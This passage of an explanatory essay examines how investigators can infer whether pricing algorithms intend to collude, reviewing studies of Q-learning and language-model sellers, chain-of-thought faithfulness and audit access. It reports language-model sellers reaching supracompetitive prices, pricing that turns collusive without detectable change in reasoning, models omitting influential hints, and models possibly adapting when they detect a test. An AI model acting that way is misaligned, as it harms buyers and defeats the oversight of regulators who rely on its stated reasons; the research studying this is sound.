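All of these results also depend on having the right planner. Skalse and Abate expect any simple model of human planning to be wrong to some degree, and cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward. The usual assumption of optimality is already known to fail for learned pricing rules, since most trained sellers could make more profit than they do.

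### The training objective is profit

An investigator can avoid this problem with pricing software, though not with people, if she has access to the developers' formula. If the formula sets discounted profit as the quantity to maximise, she does not have to infer the program's objective from its prices. In the standard market, she also knows the planner, because Q-learning is a published procedure.

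The formula shows that nobody trained the program to lose money, to match prices for the sake of matching, or to hurt a rival at any cost. It supplies the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't provide. It also gives the discount factor, which determines whether the program had any incentive to consider its rival's later reactions.

Training selects a rule for its performance in the training environment, so the rule may depend on something that merely coincided with reward there. Ward and colleagues discuss experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the trained agent ignored it and carried on to the end. Agents trained with the coin in different places did learn to go to it. The training objective was the same in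 both cases, but the learned behaviour served different goals.

A pricing rule can fail in a similar way. Suppose a program trains only with a rival that matches its last price. Price cuts don't pay against such a rival, so the program learns to charge H in every period. Suppose the firm then freezes the rule and uses it against a rival that always charges H. Charging M would now earn 0.410 a period, but the program would keep charging H and earning 0.337. Anyone who saw only the new market might think the program wanted high prices for their own sake.

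The comparison is inexact. The CoinRun agent still found its way skilfully through new levels, so it is natural to say that it had learned the wrong goal. The pricing rule returns H from a table and may have no goal of its own.

Even if a learned rule maximises profit, we can't tell from the formula whether the rule's purpose is to deter the rival, since keeping customers and deterring the rival can both raise profit.

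### Defining intention precisely

Some researchers have proposed definitions of intention that apply to means as well as ultimate ends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that a person intends an outcome of her action if she would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Applying the definition requires the agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and a number for how much she values each possible result. The definition therefore makes intention precise but doesn't show how to read it off behaviour, because those beliefs and values are most of what an investigator would need to find out.

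What a person intends also depends on which alternatives she considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. Intention also depends on which variables the model uses. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where hitting one man will stop it. The person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the man's death if the model treats them as separate events, but she intends the death if the model treats them as a single event.

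Ward and colleagues build on this work. Roughly, they say that an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the outcome some other way would make a different action at least as good. This definition includes outcomes that are means to a goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if someone handed it the beans. The definition also keeps the set of intended outcomes as small as possible, which excludes side effects.

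They also offer a version that uses only behaviour. Let Γ(E) be the policy that a system adopts in environment E, and let E* be the same environment with the outcome guaranteed. Leaving aside the conditions on side effects, the system *behaviourally intends* the outcome if

Γ(E*) ≠ Γ(E)

Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the version based on beliefs and values if the system finds the best policy in every altered environment and changes its policy only for a strict gain. Few real systems meet these conditions exactly, but they think the test is still informative for systems that come close.

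### Does the seller cut its price to deter the rival?

The drop-to-L rule is a good test case. Suppose the rival has just cut its price from H to M, and the seller responds with L. Both sellers set their next prices simultaneously, so the seller's L can influence only the rival's prices in later periods. The table shows what the seller earns in the period when it responds.

| Seller's price | If the rival goes back to H | If the rival stays at M |
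|---|---|---|
| H | 0.337 | 0.220 |
| M | 0.410 | 0.304 |
| L | 0.368 | 0.310 |

A seller could arrive at L in at least two ways. A short-sighted seller might expect the rival to stay at M, in which case L earns the most. A seller trying to deter price cuts might expect the rival to go back to H but believe that only a drop to L will prevent further cuts. It then gives up 0.042 now, the difference between M and L, to protect its later profits.

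The investigator can now guarantee that, after its next price, the rival will always charge H, whatever the seller does. The deterring seller no longer has a reason to give up the 0.042, so it charges M, while the short-sighted seller still charges L. The test identifies both sellers correctly, but only because the guarantee does not cover the rival's next price. If it did, both sellers would switch to M, and the investigator would mistake the short-sighted seller for a deterring one.

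The problem of alternatives also applies to the deterring seller's drop to L. Compared with M, the drop makes sense only as a way to influence later prices, but it also earns 0.031 more in the current period than staying at H. The seller therefore has two compatible reasons for the cut, deterring the rival and earning more now.

### Testing the rule or the learning process

In this test, a frozen policy can't take the guarantee into account, because its table's only inputs are last period's prices. It returns L after the rival charges M, even if the rival has signed a contract to charge H in every future period. According to the behavioural definition, the frozen policy therefore has no intention to deter or to make a profit.

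Being frozen isn't enough to produce this result. The CoinRun agents had also finished training, but they could see where the coin was, so moving it could change what they did. Similarly, a language model can read about the guarantee in its prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to make a user say "banana". It gave hints and stopped once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. By the behavioural definition, it intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

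Another of their tests shows how the wording of a guarantee can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, the model refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it, or that the added sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive.

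For a Q-learning seller, the investigator could test the learning process instead of the finished table. The process takes in an environment and produces a pricing rule, as Γ does in the definition. She could resume training against a scripted rival that charges H except for occasional random cuts to M, and never reacts to the seller's prices. The most profitable response is then M in every state, so the table's entry for a rival's cut should eventually change from L to M.

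That change alone wouldn't show that L had served to deter, because more training might have replaced an entry that arose by chance anyway. The investigator therefore needs a control in which a copy of the seller keeps training with its original partner. If L survives there but disappears with the scripted rival, the partner's reactions kept it in the table. She must also repeat both arms many times, because results vary from run to run.

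A positive result would be much better evidence of deterrence than the drop in price itself. But it would be evidence about the process that produced the rule, and that process may no longer be running when the firm uses the rule in a market. Ward and colleagues also admit that, under their definition, anything that adapts when an outcome is guaranteed may count as having intent. By this test, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it switches off the boiler if another heater keeps the room warm.

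### Is a purpose anything more than a useful description?

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the *intentional stance*, a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player uses this strategy against a computer when she assumes that it wants to win and will see the threat to its queen. Dennett holds that if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its insides could show otherwise. He accepts the thermostat as a minimal case, because so little of what it does needs predicting.

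Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant to refute the view that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could converse as sensibly as a person for an hour just by looking up lines. Block concludes that the intelligence belongs to the programmers and that the machine has none, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

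Someone who takes Dennett's side can reply that nobody could build the machine. If a conversation could sensibly continue in ten ways at each of 100 words, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that converses this well must use a more compact method, and that method would probably deserve to be called thinking. Block answers that the size doesn't matter, because if intelligence were just a capacity for certain behaviour, the machine would be intelligent even if it could exist only in principle.

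In the pricing case, the machine exists as a frozen Q-learning seller, which is a lookup table with only 225 entries, so the reply about size isn't available. Dennett has a better reply, that the intentional stance is justified only if it predicts well, and it predicts the frozen table badly. If the seller's cost rises, an observer who assumes that it wants profit will expect its prices to change, but they won't. Someone who has the list of entries will predict every price correctly. Dennett can therefore agree with Block that the table has no purpose of its own, without looking inside it.

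Dennett and Block would disagree about whether a seller that passes every behavioural test must have the purpose of deterring its rival. One such seller might be a program that forecasts the rival's losses before each price cut. Another might be a far larger table that stores the same responses to every cost, contract and market the investigator could present, so she could not distinguish the two by any query. On Dennett's view, both have the purpose if assuming it predicts both equally well. On Block's view, the program may have it, but the table at most preserves the purposes of whoever filled it in.

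## Do a language model's stated reasons explain its prices?

Unlike a Q-learning seller, a seller run by a language model can write out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, before it sets each price. Suppose it writes, "My rival cut to M. Dropping to L could start a price war, so I'll match." These sentences contain an input (the rival's price), a response (matching it) and a purpose (avoiding a price war). An investigator who could trust them would need far fewer tests.

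She can trust the model's stated reasons only if they are faithful, meaning that they match what drives the price. It isn't enough for them to sound sensible, because language models learn many good reasons for setting prices from human writing, and a model could probably write a convincing explanation of almost any price.

### Two prompts and two price levels

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set the prices of both sellers in the standard market. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each seller's model received its cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and "insights" it had written the period before, because the model otherwise keeps no memory between periods. Nobody gave it the demand formula or told it that its rival was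 a program. It wrote out its reasoning, updated its plans and insights, and then set a price.

The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, the instructions at the start of each request to the model. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the model should not take actions "which undermine profitability". The second encouraged it to experiment and said that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

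In 21 runs with each prompt, average prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level. The first prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The second led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When the two sellers had different prompts, the seller with the first prompt charged more and the other earned more.

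Changing only the prompt tests input dependence and shows that the wording affects the price. The extra information in the second prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference, because models given the first prompt also had the information that a lower price usually sells more.

Price levels depend on the model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was 1.79. Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the first prompt than with the second, but the average price with the second prompt was below the competitive price.

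### Price wars in the sellers' plans

To find out why the first prompt raised prices, Fish and colleagues split the GPT-4 sellers' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war". They converted each of these into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured whether it was closer to sentences about avoiding a price war or to sentences about starting one. By this measure, 221 of the 239 were about avoiding one, and about 60% of those 221 came from sellers given the first prompt.

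The prompt that led to higher prices also led the model to express more concern about price wars in its writing. But the prompt's phrase about profitability might have caused both effects separately, without the writing affecting the prices.

Results from a third prompt, a version of the second that told the model to prefer earlier profits to later ones, show that the correlation can be unreliable. A set of plans written under the third prompt was 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as one written under the second, and at least as likely as one written under the first. Yet the average price was 1.685, almost the same as under the second prompt. A prediction based on how often the plans expressed this concern would have been too high.

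### Inserting a reason into the plans

Fish and colleagues then changed the text directly. A simulation can be reset to any period, so they returned to periods 2 to 13 of each run and replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, keeping the prompt and price history the same. They did this with three different sentences, one at a time, for both sellers in all 42 runs, and compared the resulting 3,024 prices with the originals.

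Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Because the researchers changed the notes while holding the prompt fixed, this rise is evidence that the notes affected prices, which the correlation could not show. If the notes had been only a by-product of the prompt, replacing them would not have changed prices.

The replacement also removed the seller's other plans and erased its insights, which might have affected the price by itself. In a second experiment, the researchers again removed everything else but inserted sentences about undercutting the rival, and prices fell by 0.038. The removal can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions, so the difference of 0.077 between the two experiments must come from what the inserted sentences said.

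It is less clear how much of the sellers' usual pricing this explains. The insertions covered early periods, while the main price results come from periods 251 to 300. The model also read the inserted sentence before it set its price, so the experiment shows that the model acts on notes it is given, but not that its own notes contain the considerations that usually affect its prices.

Explicit mentions of price wars were also very rare. The insertion raised prices by 0.058 under the second prompt but by only 0.020 under the first. Fish and colleagues suggest this is because the first prompt already disposes the model to avoid price wars, even when it doesn't write about them. A simpler possibility is that prices under the first prompt were already higher and had less room to rise. But if Fish and colleagues are right, concern about price wars affects many prices without appearing in the plans,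 and an investigator who relied on the plans would usually miss it.

### Would a price war have followed?

A stated fear can be the seller's real reason even if the danger is imaginary. To see how sellers actually responded to each other, Fish and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a seller's price from both sellers' prices in the previous period. Under the first prompt, the coefficients were 0.484 on the seller's own last price and 0.103 on its rival's. Under the second prompt, they were 0.280 and 0.022. Fish and colleagues interpret the positive response to the rival's price as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme, which they take to be steeper under the first prompt.

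A coefficient of 0.103 is small. If a rival cut its price from H to M for one period, a drop of 0.226, the seller's price would fall by only about 0.023 in the next period and then recover. The rival would gain about 0.07 from the cut and lose about 0.02 afterwards, so the cut would be profitable. A large cut might provoke a stronger response, because the coefficient is an average over mostly ordinary price movements, but the regression provides no evidence that the sellers reacted strongly enough to deter price cuts.

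Garra found a similar difference in the text, with 73.5% of the sentences about avoiding price wars produced under the first prompt. But the response to the rival's price was weaker under that prompt, with a coefficient of 0.077, compared with 0.165 under the second. Greater concern about price wars does not seem to go reliably with harsher retaliation.

### Comparing the stated causes with the observed ones

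In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared text and prices across nine language models. In each run, two identical models competed in the standard market for 300 rounds. Every round, each model saw both sellers' last prices and its own total profit, reasoned step by step, and chose a price between 0 and 4. As in the earlier experiment, one prompt emphasised long-run profit and the other also mentioned that a lower price could attract customers.

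Their method produces two graphs, in which a link between two variables means that one affects the other.

1. A separate language model reads the reasoning from each round and lists every claim that one variable affects another. The variables include prices, sales, profit, market share and the risk of a price war.
2. A claimed link enters the *stated graph* if it appears in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.
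3. Statistical tests on the record of prices, sales and profits produce the *behavioural graph*. One of these is Granger causality, and the other can also detect links within a single round. A link needs to pass only one of them.
4. To compare models fairly, Lee and Park keep only the four variables that every model mentioned, which are the seller's own price, the rival's price, the seller's own sales and its own profit.

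Let J be the number of links that appear in both graphs, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Let φ be the share of the common links that point in the same direction. The formula for *structural faithfulness* then simplifies to

C = (3J + 2φ + 1) / 6

Lee and Park say they rescale C to run from 0 to 1, but most of their published scores match the unscaled version, which would still give two graphs with nothing in common a score of 0.17.

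A stated reason can be structurally faithful, correctly reporting that an input affects the price, and still leave out the direction of the response. For example, a seller that matches its rival's price and one that always undercuts it can both truthfully write that the rival's price affects their own. Lee and Park therefore measure *intent faithfulness* separately.

They use key words to label each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They label the seller's price competitive if it is below the rival's last price, cooperative if it is above, and neutral if the two are about the same. They then compare how often each label occurs in the text and in the prices, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If Q is the set of proportions in the text, B the set in the prices, and M the average of the two, the divergence is

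½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) + ½ Σ B log₂(B/M)

where each sum runs over the three labels. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A seller whose text was cooperative in half the rounds and neutral in the rest, but whose prices always matched the rival's, would score 0.31.

### Results for nine models

The table gives averages across both prompts. The last two columns come from the experiments with two sellers.

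| Model | Collusion index, two sellers (reported) | The same index, recomputed | Collusion index, three sellers | Structural faithfulness (higher is better) | Divergence in posture (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
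| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.69 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −1.29 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | −1.38 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −1.66 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The index is the profit version, so a negative value means that the sellers earned less than they would under ordinary competition. The recomputed column corrects an apparent mistake. Lee and Park give the competitive and monopoly profits for two sellers as 0.183 and 0.316, but the market they describe yields 0.223 and 0.337. They seem to have computed the index from the lower pair, because its highest value in any round is 1.16, which is what full monopoly profit would score on that scale. Competitive profit would score about 0.30 instead of 0. On the corrected scale, Sonnet and GPT-5 still earn profits clearly above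 the competitive level, Haiku's are barely above it, and Mistral's are not above it.

The correction doesn't change the order of the models, so the paper's main finding is also unchanged. Sonnet was the most collusive model and had one of the lower structural scores. GPT-5 had the highest structural score and was also collusive. Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between collusion and structural faithfulness across the nine models, but the scores they publish give +0.50. Nine models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, but there is no sign that sellers whose reasoning matches their behaviour are more likely to compete.

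The two Claude models had the smallest divergence in posture. Lee and Park report the lowest value for Sonnet in their text but for Haiku in their table. When the Claude models wrote that they meant to cooperate, they generally set prices to match. The six open models had larger divergences, with Mistral's close to GPT-5's, and none of the six used cooperative language.

With three sellers, coordination was harder and the collusive models' profits were lower, but all three proprietary models still had a positive average index. These averages come from six runs per model, and the results varied widely between runs. Under the profit prompt, for example, Sonnet's index averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69.

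### How much the graphs can establish

A model could earn most of the available credit for structural faithfulness by correctly stating some basic economics, even if its account of its own decisions was wrong. The four variables form six pairs, and the market's formulas connect five of them. A seller's sales depend on both prices, and its profit depends on both prices and its sales, however the seller chooses its price. Only the sixth pair, the two sellers' prices, directly concerns how one seller responds to the other.

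The low threshold for stated links also raises GPT-5's score. A claim counts if the model makes it in at least 5 of 300 rounds, so a claim made once every 60 rounds counts as much as one made every round. When Lee and Park required a claim to appear in 60 rounds, GPT-5's overlap fell from 0.92 to 0.59 and its overall score from 0.94 to 0.77. Qwen-2.5 14B then came first, with 0.78. Lee and Park say their conclusions are robust to the threshold. That seems true of their finding no clear link between faithfulness and collusion, but not of GPT-5's first place.

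The model that reads the reasoning makes mistakes too. In a check of 40 texts, it found 119 of the 128 claims that human readers identified and added 18 false ones. In 13 of those 18, it picked up a real claim but attached it to the wrong cause, for example by recording an effect of the seller's own price as an effect of the rival's. Confusing those two effects would be a serious error for an investigator who wants to know whether a seller is responding to its rival.

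The behavioural graph is itself an inference, and steady prices can hide a real dependence. This matters most for the test with three sellers, which makes a simpler comparison between how often each seller's text mentions each rival and the results of Granger tests on the sellers' prices. In Lee and Park's example runs, GPT-5's text and prices both showed all six possible links between sellers. Sonnet's text also showed all six, but its prices showed only one.

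Lee and Park count Sonnet's missing links as a failure of faithfulness. But the price path they show for Sonnet settles near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stays there, while GPT-5's includes a price war and a recovery. Sonnet's low score may mean only that its sellers had nothing to respond to, even if they were watching their rivals closely and ready to respond, as their text implied.

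The published scores for three sellers also don't follow from Lee and Park's definition. The GPT-5 example should score 1 because every link matches, but the paper reports 0.68.

The posture measure also has gaps. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price in every round count as neutral, because each matches the other's last price. If their text is also neutral, they score a perfect 0, which gives no sign of collusion. The measure also compares totals instead of individual rounds. A seller could still score 0 if it wrote cooperatively while undercutting its rival for 150 rounds, then wrote competitively while charging more than its rival for the other 150.

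Lee and Park conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning cannot serve as the only safeguard against collusion. Their results support this, since the reasoning can be a faithful account of collusion, which a consistency check would not flag. Their subtitle makes a stronger claim, that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. This goes beyond the evidence, because they didn't test whether someone reading the text could identify the collusive sellers. They acknowledge that a regulator could have recognised the Claude models' coordination from the reasoning alone.

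### Sellers told not to collude

An investigator might also take the firm's own instructions as evidence of purpose. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those instructions forbid collusion. They used a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with two sellers in the standard market and 20 runs of 300 periods for each prompt. Prices started near the competitive level.

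| Instructions | Average price | Profit-based collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.442 |
| Maximise profit and collude | 1.782 | 0.611 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.188 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.068 | 0.013 |

Telling the sellers to avoid collusion raised the average price almost to the monopoly level, but profits fell. Two sellers that both charged a steady 1.90 would have earned nearly the full monopoly profit, so the actual prices must have differed greatly between the sellers or varied widely. Riemer and colleagues attribute the result to less rational pricing. The high prices therefore don't show that the model secretly disobeyed.

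The result may also be limited to small models. Riemer and colleagues report that the same instructions worked better with GPT-5.4. Garra found that warning DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers that the market was monitored reduced the price-based index under the first prompt from 0.57 to 0.24, although prices in most runs stayed above the competitive level. An instruction not to collude is therefore evidence of what the firm asked for, but it does not reliably predict what the firm's program will charge.

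A model's general assurances are no better as a guide to its prices. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not. It described collusion as forming a cartel, and the answer may have been accurate in that sense. But the answer included no warning about the supracompetitive prices that GPT-4 sellers charged in the experiments.

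### When text and behaviour come apart

A language model's written plans can also suggest more cooperation than its prices show. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers, all controlled by language models, traded metal over 30 rounds. When the sellers could not message each other, their private plans still showed signs of cooperation, but after the first ten rounds they did not ask for more than the competitive price. An investigator who read only the plans would have suspected collusion that was not raising prices.

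The opposite mismatch is more worrying for a regulator. Riemer and colleagues found that a model's pricing could change from nearly competitive to highly collusive without a change in its reasoning text that other language models could detect. A lack of suspicious reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a seller is competing.

Earlier research outside pricing also gave reason for caution about models' stated reasons. In one common test, researchers insert a hint into a question and check whether the model changes its answer to match. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. According to Lee and Park, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, found that models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. Lee and Park also cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which models named features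 they had not relied on, and one from 2023 in which larger models sometimes gave less faithful reasoning than smaller ones.

The advantage of the hint test over the comparison of graphs is that the experimenter knows the hint mattered, because she inserted it and saw the answer change. She doesn't have to infer what caused the model's answers from a record of its behaviour. But hints are a special case, and a model that doesn't mention one may still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately.

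### Why imperfect text is still worth reading

A model's reasoning text can be useful even when it is unfaithful. Korbak and colleagues (2025) call the chance to read a model's reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety" in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and the pricing experiments partly support both adjectives. The insertion experiment shows that plans can affect prices when the model reads them back in the next period. In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, an explicit instruction to collude clearly changed the reasoning text, so the text might help expose such an instruction even if a firm had deleted the prompt.

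Text that describes a plan to keep prices up is a good reason to investigate further, but an investigator shouldn't be reassured if she finds none. The text can also help her decide what to test. If a model writes "I'll match any cut," she can lower a competitor's price and check whether the model matches it. A numerical pricing rule doesn't give her any indication of which of thousands of situations to try first.

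She should check it by putting the model in the situation rather than asking what it would do. Fish and colleagues chose not to ask their sellers to report their strategies, because earlier research had found language models unreliable at this. In the three-price game, she could query the model repeatedly with the rival's last price set to H, M and L, and see whether it matches the rival's price.

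To test a stated purpose, such as deterring further cuts, she could add the guarantee from the earlier deterrence test to the prompt, telling the model that the rival will always charge H after the model's next price. If the model still drops to L, deterrence is probably not its reason.

Lee and Park recommend a test of this kind, in which the investigator presents a seller with hypothetical moves by its competitors and checks whether the seller's stated reasoning still holds. They warn that the test takes more computing power than reading the text and may fail if the model detects it and adapts its reasoning.

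## How much does access to the inside of the system add?

A language model that detects a test may answer differently than it would in a real market, and a numerical program may contain a response that the investigator's queries never trigger. If she suspects either, she might ask the firm for the program itself. With a neural network, she could then inspect the *weights*, which are the values fixed by training, and the *activations*, which are the values the network computes from the weights for each input. Researchers call this white-box access and disagree about how much it adds to queries.

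### The dispute over query access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a system will miss too much. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they choose the ones that seem relevant and tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, such as the seller's drop to L after one particular sequence of ten prices. Anyone reading the seller's code would see that exception at once. With access to the inside of a neural network, an auditor can calculate how each small change to the input would change the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues report that such searches find weaknesses in image systems much more effectively than unguided ones. They work less easily on text, because nobody can change a word by a small amount.

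Queries also show only the combined effect of a system's parts. A pricing service might consist of a learned model followed by a filter that caps its prices. The model could output the monopoly price every time, and the auditor wouldn't find out while the filter was on.

The results also depend on which inputs the auditor picks. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can change the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. They add that explanations drawn from queries are often unreliable, as are language models' accounts of themselves, and that a query can reveal a failure without revealing which part of the system to repair. They therefore want auditors to have the weights and activations, and what they call outside-the-box access to the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

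Cen and Alur agree that queries aren't always enough, so the dispute is mostly about what access auditors should get by default. They defend queries as the minimum for four reasons. Queries don't expose trade secrets, and they let an auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. The same audit works on many kinds of model and still works after the developer redesigns one, and it is easy to repeat. To test a firm's human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to assemble them all and give them sample applications, and they could misreport how they usually decide.

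The results of a query audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice if the policy is frozen and the firm really uses it, but not if the developer adjusts the answers to a known test. Cen and Alur's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" is therefore too strong, and they themselves list manipulation among the problems still to solve.

Their advice on when to look inside the system is more useful. The auditor should first state the hypothesis she wants to test and then ask what evidence could reject it. New York City, for example, requires employers who use hiring software to have an auditor compare selection rates by sex and race. That law concerns outcomes, so queries with a realistic set of applicants are probably enough. Queries are probably also enough for an authority that wants to know whether a seller cuts its price after its rival does, but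 not for one that wants to know what inside the program produces the cut.

Developers may be able to give auditors white-box access while protecting their secrets, which weakens secrecy as an objection. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Internal inspection would still take extra work, because it has to be adapted to the particular model.

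### Reading a variable and changing it

Suppose a neural network sets prices by the drop-to-L rule. One of its activations, h, is 0 when the rival last charged H and 1 when the rival charged less. With L coded as 0 and H as 1, the last layer computes the price as 1 − h. Another activation, g, always equals h, but the last layer gives it a weight of zero. The investigator knows none of this and sees only a few hundred unlabelled numbers. She can proceed in three steps.

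1. *Read the variable.* She runs the network on many pairs of past prices, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from them whether the rival has cut its price. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network. The network may still make no use of it, since a probe works just as well on g as on h.

2. *Change it.* She enters a rival's price of H but overwrites h with the value it had in a run where the rival charged M. The price falls to L. When she overwrites g in the same way, nothing happens. She now has evidence about the mechanism, namely that h carries the information to the price, which she could not have obtained from queries alone.

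3. *Check the prediction.* She writes down the algorithm she thinks the network follows: find out whether the rival has cut, then charge L if so and H if not. She uses it to predict the price after every possible swap of this kind, and counts how often the network agrees. Researchers call the share of correct predictions interchange intervention accuracy, and a score of 1 means that the algorithm and the network never disagree.

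A probe that fails can also be informative. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a language model panders to its users' politics. She could collect hundreds of even-handed answers and still not be sure of the next one. If no probe could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, she would have stronger evidence, because a model can't act on information it doesn't contain. In practice, though, a probe may fail only because it is too simple to find the information.

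None of the three steps shows why the seller drops its price. A programmer guarding against faulty data might have built in the same h. To test for deterrence, the investigator would need to find a different variable, such as a forecast of the rival's future prices. She could then overwrite the forecast with "H in every later period", which is the earlier guarantee applied from the inside. If the seller then charged M instead of L, its forecast of the rival's behaviour must have helped cause the drop to L.

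This version of the test has two advantages over putting a promise in a language model's prompt. It doesn't depend on the model believing the promise, and it can distinguish a program that forecasts from a lookup table that gives the same answers. But the investigator has to be right that the numbers she overwrote were a forecast.

### One network, many perfect explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how sure anyone can be of such a label, using networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their simplest network computes XOR, a function that takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A seller with two rivals would follow this rule if it reacted when one of them cut its price but not when both did.

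An even smaller network shows how two explanations can both fit. It computes two activations, A − B and B − A, and halves any that are negative. It outputs 1 if their sum is above zero.

| A | B | First activation | Second activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One investigator counts an activation of 1 as "yes" and anything lower as "no". On her account, the first activation means "only A is on", the second means "only B is on", and the output is 1 if either is "yes". Another investigator counts −0.5 as "no" and anything higher as "yes". On his account, the first activation means "it is not the case that only B is on", the second means "it is not the case that only A is on", and the output is 1 unless both are "yes". Both accounts fit all four rows.

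We can decide between them with a swap. If we enter 0 and 0 and overwrite the first activation with 1, its value when only A is on, the sum and the output both rise to 1, as the first account predicts. The second account predicts 0, because both activations count as "yes" before and after the swap. This is a good reason to prefer explanations that correctly predict the results of interventions over those that only fit the activations.

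But interventions don't always rule out every explanation except one. The network that Méloux and colleagues trained had two layers of three activations each. They found 85 different circuits, or parts of the network, that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They then took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where every swap had the result the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm, so the strictest test available supported both.

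In larger networks, more explanations passed the swap test. The median rose from 8 to 3,700 as the layers grew from two activations to five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

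An investigator with the weights still knows exactly how the network calculates every price, but she may lack a unique description of that calculation in terms people can understand. This doesn't matter for making predictions, as long as each description correctly predicts the effect of every change. It matters a great deal if the accusation is that the program contains a step for detecting undercutting, because one valid description might include such a step and another might not.

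### Do auditors find more with internal access?

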